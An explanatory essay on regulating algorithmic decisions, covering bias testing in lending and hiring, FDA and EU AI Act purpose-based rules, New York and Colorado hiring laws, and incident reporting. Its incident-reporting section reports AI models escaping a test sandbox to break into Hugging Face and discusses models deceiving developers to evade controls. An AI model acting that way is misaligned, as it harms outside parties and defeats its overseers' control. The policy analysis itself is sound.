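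Bartlett and colleagues object that people define fair outcomes in incompatible ways. They cite a tool that Richard Berk and colleagues designed to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Berk's team adjusted it so that released defendants from minority and non-minority groups would be rearrested for violent crimes at the same rate. Because minority defendants had a higher rearrest rate overall, the tool had to apply different risk standards to the two groups. It recommended detaining some low-risk minority defendants and releasing some higher-risk defendants from the other group.

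They also think that changing a model to produce better results for one race would probably be illegal after *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court case about New Haven's firefighters. When an accurate model still produces unequal results because of differences in wealth or income, they prefer open remedies such as subsidised loans. This is a serious objection to adjusting prices by race but a weaker one to measuring the disparity, because a regulator that finds a gap can ask the lender to look for a better model without telling it to favour anyone.

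Gillis leaves the hardest choices to regulators, including how large a gap is acceptable. Until regulators decide, a lender that runs the tests cannot know whether it has passed.

### What input rules do well

A ban on using race gives a company a clear rule to follow before it builds a model. The ban is also easier to enforce against software than against people. A lender that has kept records of a model's inputs can show that race was not among them, but a loan officer who meets an applicant cannot prove that the applicant's race played no part in the decision. A lender can comply with the basic ban without collecting data on race, although it needs that data to check for proxies.

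Early rules are especially useful where later penalties are small. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes a case that ended with a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. That sum is negligible for a large company, though the case also required developing non-discriminatory alternatives.

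Banning race as an input is a reasonable way to stop lenders and employers from using it openly, and a list of suspicious variables may prevent some careless choices of inputs. But following these rules is not good evidence that a model's results will be fair, so a company that follows them should still have to test those results.

### When there is no list of variables

Input rules are harder to apply to language models, which often work from documents. An employer that asks a model to rank CVs gives it every word in them. The employer can delete the names, but Derek Mobley's CV would still mention Morehouse College, and other people's might mention a women's football team or a degree from 1984. Telling the model to ignore race or age leaves that information in its input. The accountability test does not work well here either, because there is no fixed set of inputs to split into a target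 and a remainder.

The employer could use the language model only to fill in a form for each applicant, with fields such as years of experience and relevant licences, and have a simpler program score the form. Reviewers would then have a list of inputs to examine. They would also need to check that the language model fills in the form equally well for everyone, since it might describe the same experience more generously for some applicants than for others.

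Testing the model's decisions directly is often easier. A tester can give it the same CV twice, changing only a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. Suppose the tester does this with 1,000 CVs, and the model shortlists 250 under both names, 50 only under the first and 20 only under the second. If the name made no difference, a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Pairing the CVs makes the test more sensitive because everything except the name stays the same. If the tester had instead compared 1,000 different applicants from each group, the same shortlisting rates, 30% and 27%, would not differ significantly (z ≈ 1.5).

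A paired test shows whether the model responds to the name, but not how it treats the rest of the CV. A model could ignore names and still mark people down for gaps in employment, which would affect more women than men. To find that kind of disparity, the employer has to compare results for realistic groups of applicants, and then ask whether any differences are related to the job.

Both tests work best when the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. If the model writes references or gives career advice, the tester must first decide what to compare, such as how often it recommends senior jobs. The results may also change with the wording of the instructions or a new version of the model, so an employer would need to repeat the tests after changing either.

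## What happens when duties depend on what a system is used for?

A language model that ranks CVs has no fixed list of inputs for a regulator to approve, and any disparity in its rankings may take months to show up. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by regulating what a system is used for. Duties then apply to any program that decides who gets a job interview, however it is built.

For decades, product law has based duties on the use a maker states for its product, called the "intended purpose" or, in the US, the "intended use". The maker knows it before the first sale, and anyone can read it on the label. Under recent laws on hiring software in New York City and Colorado, duties depend on what the buyer does with the product. The buyer's use is closer to the harm, but much harder for outsiders to see.

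### Medical devices

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A wristband that measures a runner's pulse for training is usually not a medical device. If the maker advertises the same wristband for detecting an irregular heartbeat, it becomes one, and the maker must follow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for devices.

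The FDA determines a product's intended use from the maker's "objective intent", which it can infer from advertisements, the product's design and how the company sells it, so a disclaimer is not decisive. A company that prints "for fitness only" on the box but sends staff to sell the product to heart clinics is still selling a medical device. However, under a 2021 rule, the FDA does not infer a new intended use for an authorised device solely because the maker knows that doctors use it for that purpose, so a device can be widely used for a purpose that nobody has reviewed.

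The intended use and its risks then determine the device's class, and the class determines most of the duties.

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual requirement before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | Register and list the product, usually without FDA review |
| II | Moderate | Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans | Clearance by comparison with an earlier device |
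| III | High | Implanted pacemaker | Approval based on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective |

To get clearance, the maker picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, that is normally enough. If it differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device with no predicate starts in class III, but the maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class. If the FDA agrees, later products can use that device as their predicate.

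The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them through clearance, which compares a new device with one already on the market, called its predicate. This comparison is cheaper than a full trial and reasonable when the predicate is well understood, but small losses can add up. Suppose a program catches 95% of strokes, and each successor catches two percentage points fewer than its predicate. A modest study could easily miss a drop that small. The fifth successor would catch only 85%, even though every comparison had found the new program about as good as the last.

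A stated use also makes it clear what to test. A program for spotting strokes needs to work on scans from people who may be having one, so a reviewer can ask for evidence that it does. The FDA can revisit a device after reports of failures, but the device's class gives the agency a reason to look before anyone is hurt.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act borrows this approach. It defines intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider (usually the developer) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under Article 6, that purpose can make a system high-risk in two ways.

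The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two main cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by existing EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes software for filtering job applications or judging whether a person can repay a loan.

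Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess for themselves whether the system meets those requirements.

Providers can also decide that their system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, shown here with examples from hiring.

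| What the system is meant to do | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sort applications by language |
| Improve work that a person has already finished | Tidy the wording of a manager's assessment |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Point out that one interviewer marks much lower than usual |
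| Prepare for an assessment | Translate applicants' certificates |

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, including predictions of performance at work. A program that scores applicants therefore stays high-risk even if the employer gives its score little weight.

A provider that claims the exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. Without it, outsiders could not tell that a provider had exempted itself. A provider that wrongly believes its system is outside Annex III altogether still won't register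 it.

None of these duties apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hiring program that goes on sale in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

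### Models with no single purpose

The maker of a chatbot cannot state its purpose in a sentence, as the maker of a stroke detector can, because customers use the same model to write code, plan holidays and ask about a lump they have found. If the maker lists no medical use, the chatbot is probably not a medical device, even if many people ask it for a diagnosis. For example, when OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

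Such a statement can be honest. If the company also designs the product to send people with worrying symptoms to a doctor, it reduces the risk as well as its legal exposure. But a company could put the same statement on its label and do nothing else. The FDA's concept of "objective intent" lets the agency consider some evidence beyond the label, although a general chatbot's design and advertising may not point to any particular use.

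Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. On a plain reading, a bakery that asks a chatbot to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk AI system. It would then need technical documentation for a model it did not build and could not inspect. The original developer normally has to help, but not if it has clearly specified, for instance in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The bakery could then have to meet its duties without the information it needs from the developer.

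A purpose trigger also misses dangerous uses that no developer intends and no legitimate user wants, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. This is one reason the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with the compute threshold as their main trigger.

### When does software "substantially assist" an employer?

New York City put its duties on employers, who know what they use the software for. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

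The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and compares the rates as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median a third as often as the highest-scoring groups. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure could be partly due to chance. But even if the figure were reliable, this law would allow the employer to publish the audit and keep using the tool.

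The audit uses the race and sex categories from the federal reports that the EEOC voted to end in December 2026, so the city may soon have to define the categories itself.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule gives that phrase three possible meanings:

- The employer relies only on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output.
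- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on a weighting that applicants never see. That weighting may not reflect how much the software affects the result. Suppose an employer shortlists people by a total score, with the software's score weighted at 30% and the scores of two recruiters at 35% each. The software has the lowest weight, so it appears to fall outside the law. But the recruiters give nearly everyone similar scores, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while the software's scores have a standard deviation of 20. If the three scores are unrelated, the software accounts for about 94% of the variation in the totals and largely determines who is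 shortlisted.

This can happen without an employer trying to avoid the audit, but one that wants to avoid it can adjust the weights until another criterion counts for at least as much as the tool's output. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* explains that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. The state bills it describes would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

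### 391 employers and 18 audits

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

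| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. This does not show that most employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" hiring decisions. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for the jobs, or put everything on a page they failed to find. Only some of these cases are violations, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues named this situation null compliance.

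The compliance rate is unknown because the study could not establish how many employers used a covered tool. If 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, the 14 audits would mean that about half of those users complied. If 50% did, only about one in ten complied. No one could tell which is closer to the truth without the power to demand records. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

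The published audits are not a fair sample of the tools either. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city. Employers are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

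Withholding a bad audit can be cheaper than publishing it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that, or just under $550,000 for a full year. A discrimination lawsuit that used the published ratios as evidence could cost much more. An employer that publishes a poor result takes a legal risk that an employer with no audit avoids. Lenders' lawyers described the same disincentive for voluntary testing.

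The sample leans towards graduate jobs at large employers, and the students searched only months after the law took effect, so compliance may have improved since. The law also seems to have had some effect that the counts do not show, as one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. That change helped applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than the software, and nobody has to audit recruiters.

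Wright and colleagues would tie the law to the system's purpose, so that it covers any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This definition would remove the argument about weights, because a vendor that sells ranking software can hardly deny that it ranks people. Employers would also send their audits to one public collection. An employer could still hide that it had bought the software, so the city would need to ask vendors who their customers are or inspect employers directly.

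### The city's own search

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called it "ineffective" in their December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

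The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists of employers with published audits from which the 32 names came. The review therefore covered the employers most willing to accept that the law applied to them, and it could not identify employers that should have published an audit but had not published one.

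The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because under this law there would be little evidence either way. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising demonstrations of the tools, better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to look for violations on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

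The department may be less passive now. Sam Levine, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, with more money and staff. More inspections would help catch employers that hide a covered tool, but they wouldn't affect employers whose weightings legitimately keep them outside the law.

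### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, went much further than New York's. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as a job, a loan, housing or health care. Although a system's use determined whether the law applied, the duty concerned outcomes. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful disparate impact.

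The law gave deployers a reason to look for disparities before anyone complained. Its weakness was that companies could not be sure how much they had to do to meet the "reasonable care" standard. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson found that this kind of uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. Colorado listed what would count in a company's favour, mainly a risk management programme and regular impact assessments, but businesses complained about the paperwork. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but criticised its "complex compliance regime".

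The legislature delayed the law until June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it during the case, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI might ask the court to block the new law too.

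| | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Looking for problems | Risk management policy, impact assessments, reports to the attorney general | None of these |
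| Before the decision | Notice | Notice |
| After a bad result for the person | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |

Mayer Brown (2026) lists the reports, impact assessments and risk management policy among the duties the new law eliminates. ZwillGen calls what remains "largely a transparency regime" with a few consumer rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by contrast, describes the law as far from deregulatory, because its notice duties and individual rights reach a wider range of businesses and activities.

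Colorado's new AI law imposes much lighter duties than the original, but parts of its trigger are broader. It covers any technology that computes a score or recommendation from personal data to help make a decision about someone, so an old-fashioned credit formula can count even if it involves no AI. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* adds that the bill removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses. But the law still largely exempts medical devices overseen by the FDA, as well as health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when those organisations make employment decisions.

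### What "materially influence" covers

In Colorado, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The employer whose software counts for 30% of the total would plainly be covered, although it might escape New York's test. Changing the weights would not exempt the employer unless it made the software's part in the decision trivial, and actually doing so would reduce the risk.

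The phrase still leaves doubtful cases. The employer has to give notice before using the tool, when it may not yet know how much the tool will affect its decisions. The attorney general may adopt rules with examples and presumptions to settle such cases. An unsure employer can post a notice on its website at almost no cost and without revealing anything a plaintiff could use. In New York, admitting that a tool is covered means paying for an audit and publishing the results. Employers in Colorado therefore have much less reason to argue that the law does not apply, although notices would tell applicants very little if every employer posted one just in case.

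The law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. Without this exclusion, an employer might need to give notice every time a recruiter used a translation program. But summaries are one of the main ways a general-purpose model could affect hiring. If a language model summarises a CV and leaves out the most relevant job, the recruiter may reject the applicant even though the model scored no one.

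The law also excludes chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, provided that a use policy prohibits using their output in consequential decisions and no person markets, configures or intends them for such decisions. If "a person" includes employers, an employer that configures a chatbot to screen applicants loses the exclusion whatever the policy says. If it means only the developer, the developer's policy would protect the employer too. The first reading fits the text better, since the law does not limit the term to developers.

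Stated purpose matters even more for developers. They owe deployers documents only for uses they marketed, configured or contracted for, and in a state-law discrimination case they are liable under the new Act only for such uses. A developer can therefore limit its liability by describing its product narrowly, but will then struggle to sell it for hiring. The Act also voids contract terms that would make one side pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor cannot use its standard contract to shift its share of the liability onto a small employer.

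### Clearer duties, fewer discoveries

A business can now tell fairly easily whether it has complied, because the law requires specific steps, such as posting a notice and sending an explanation within 30 days. Applicants can check these steps too, which they could not do with a duty of reasonable care. The law also defines human review in some detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply accept the software's output.

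In exchange, Colorado gave up impact assessments, the duty most likely to reveal a pattern across applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool leads an employer to reject 600 of the men and 750 of the women. The selection rate is then 25% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of about 0.63. All 1,350 rejected applicants would get a letter about the tool's role in their own case. Even if every letter were accurate, none would reveal the gap, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate it. An impact assessment under the old law might have found the gap, and an audit in New York would have found it if the employer accepted that it needed one.

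A rejected applicant can still sue under state discrimination law. The rejection letter has to disclose that software played a part, and the applicant can then ask for the name of the software and its developer, which helps a lawyer start building a case. Derek Mobley had to infer from the speed of his rejections that software was involved. But the applicant would still need data on the other applicants, and the Act requires only the records needed to show compliance with its own rules, such as which version of the software was in use.

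Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to provide notices and explanations, so private parties cannot sue over a missing one. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, based on an estimate that the department would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

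## What do incident reports trigger, and how much do they miss?

Colorado's new law gives every rejected applicant an explanation but doesn't require anyone to look for patterns across the rejections. Incident reporting is meant to reveal such patterns among accidents. A company that learns of a serious failure has to tell a public body, which can compare it with other failures and decide whether to act.

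Under most laws, an incident triggers only a duty to report it. Whether an inquiry or recall follows depends on what other powers the regulator has and whether it uses them.

### Six reporting duties

California and New York require frontier developers to report incidents. The EU AI Act also requires incident reports for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55), but its reporting requirement for high-risk systems (Article 73) does not apply yet. The older American reporting rules for medical devices and automated vehicles are useful comparisons because they have produced years of reports.

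| Rule | What counts | Who reports | Deadline | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from tampering with a model or loss of control; some deception by a model | Frontier developers | 15 days | State review; the state may pass the report on |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Much the same |
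| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | The Commission can require fixes or restrict the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | As in Article 55 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate, and the authority must respond within 7 days |
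| US medical device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturers; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger is urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | Warning, inquiry or recall |
| US crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Crashes in which an automated system was on within the last 30 seconds | Named manufacturers and operators | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless cars | Defect inquiry or recall |

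California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only one kind of incident counts without causing harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

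The device rule is much wider. If a program for spotting strokes crashes during a scan and a doctor notices in time, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if it would probably cause serious harm the next time.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, a difference that METR (2026) highlights, but when the clock starts may matter as much as its length. California's starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York's starts earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its suspicions unconfirmed. Both states have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to the appropriate authority, such as the police, according to Davis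 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not require an investigation or let the office take a model out of use. A large developer that breaks the law can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For models below the compute threshold, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, SB 53 only encourages developers to report.

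### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also said the case fell below the law's reporting threshold.

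OpenAI had lost control of its models for a time, but nobody died or was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves deception as the remaining criterion. KQED takes the exception for safety tests to cover OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because the exception is for tests designed to elicit deception, and this one measured hacking. Even if the exception doesn't apply, the models would have needed to deceive OpenAI to meet the criterion, and breaking through a barrier doesn't necessarily deceive the person who put it there.

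New York's original definition would probably have covered the break-in. It included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as the model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The National Law Review also lists the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of technical controls. New York dropped this wording when it aligned its law with California's. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, which compares the three states, summarises Illinois's definition in much the same terms as California's.

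California deliberately started with a narrow definition. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because reporting systems in other fields had collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. They also wanted agencies to review the criteria often and perhaps have the power to widen them. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers the law should cover, but not of what counts as an incident, so widening the definition will probably take a new law.

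In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations calling for broader incident reporting. They followed what the state describes as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. If most of those incidents resembled the Hugging Face case, California's trigger did not cover them.

The state did act against OpenAI, but by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, claiming that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). So a prosecutor with general powers can respond, about four months later, to an incident that no AI law requires anyone to report. But Bonta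 needed to know about the incident. OpenAI had published its own account, and another developer might decide it is safer to say nothing.

### How many incidents go unreported?

Nobody outside the state government can say how many reports developers have filed under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) pointed out this limit on transparency before SB 53 took effect. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. If that summary shows no incidents, the problem of null compliance will arise again, because readers won't know whether developers had nothing to report or failed to report it.

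Medicine offers the best evidence of how much a reporting system can miss. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

Underreporting may have been worse for medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that the more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it. Congress responded by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

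At such rates of underreporting, an inquiry triggered by a set number of reports can start months late. Suppose a device causes 20 serious incidents a month, and the regulator opens an inquiry after ten reports. The inquiry starts after two weeks if every incident is reported, but after more than eight months, and about 167 incidents, if 94% go unreported.

These rates are not a forecast for frontier AI, because most of the drug studies concern busy doctors who had little to gain from filling in a form, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers, logs and a legal duty to report. However, Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. A developer also has a stronger motive than a doctor not to report, because the report concerns its own product.

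Mandatory reports can also arrive late. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined more than four million reports that device manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2019 and 2022. 71% had clearly arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is the most visible result an incident report can have. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled medical devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

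The study supports more testing before sale at least as much as it supports relying on reports afterwards. The 43% figure means that the system caught many faults within a year of authorisation, but better testing would often have found faults that appear so soon, and FDA clearance usually requires no clinical trial.

The 60 devices are also a minimum, because a recall requires someone to notice the fault. A program that misses one stroke in ten instead of one in twenty looks normal to the doctor using it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more customers, and so more people who notice faults.

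### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had issued its crash-reporting order two years earlier. The version then in force required a report within a day and an update after ten days. Cruise filed both, but neither mentioned the dragging, the part of the accident most clearly attributable to its software.

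Cruise staff also met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems had probably prevented some of the regulators from seeing the dragging, and that nobody from Cruise described it aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it first heard about it from another agency.

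| Date | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars, and its chief executive resigns |
| June 2024 | California's utilities regulator imposes a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
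| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage and took only three weeks. California could take the permits away because driverless taxis need them to operate, but frontier models don't need a permit.

SB 53 is also weaker than the crash order on updates, which mattered in Cruise's case. It requires a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and a developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. New York's law also makes updates optional. A developer in Cruise's position could still break SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would have to show that the omission was misleading. If updates were compulsory, the prosecutor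 would only have to show that the developer knew the omitted facts and did not file an update.

### How much does a clean record prove?

When there are no incidents, a regulator needs to know whether that is evidence of safety or whether the system has not run for long enough. Suppose each trial has the same small probability *p* of an accident. The chance of no accidents in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

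(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without an accident, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car's rate is lower, its maker needs about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^-8)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than human drivers', the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

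Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, has made these numbers look more attainable. It reported driving 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and nearly 200 million by February 2026. Even at its summer 2025 rate of about 10 million miles a month, it has probably passed 275 million by now.

But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle struck him. Nobody has seriously blamed the software for either death, but the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving these out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

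| Deaths counted | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

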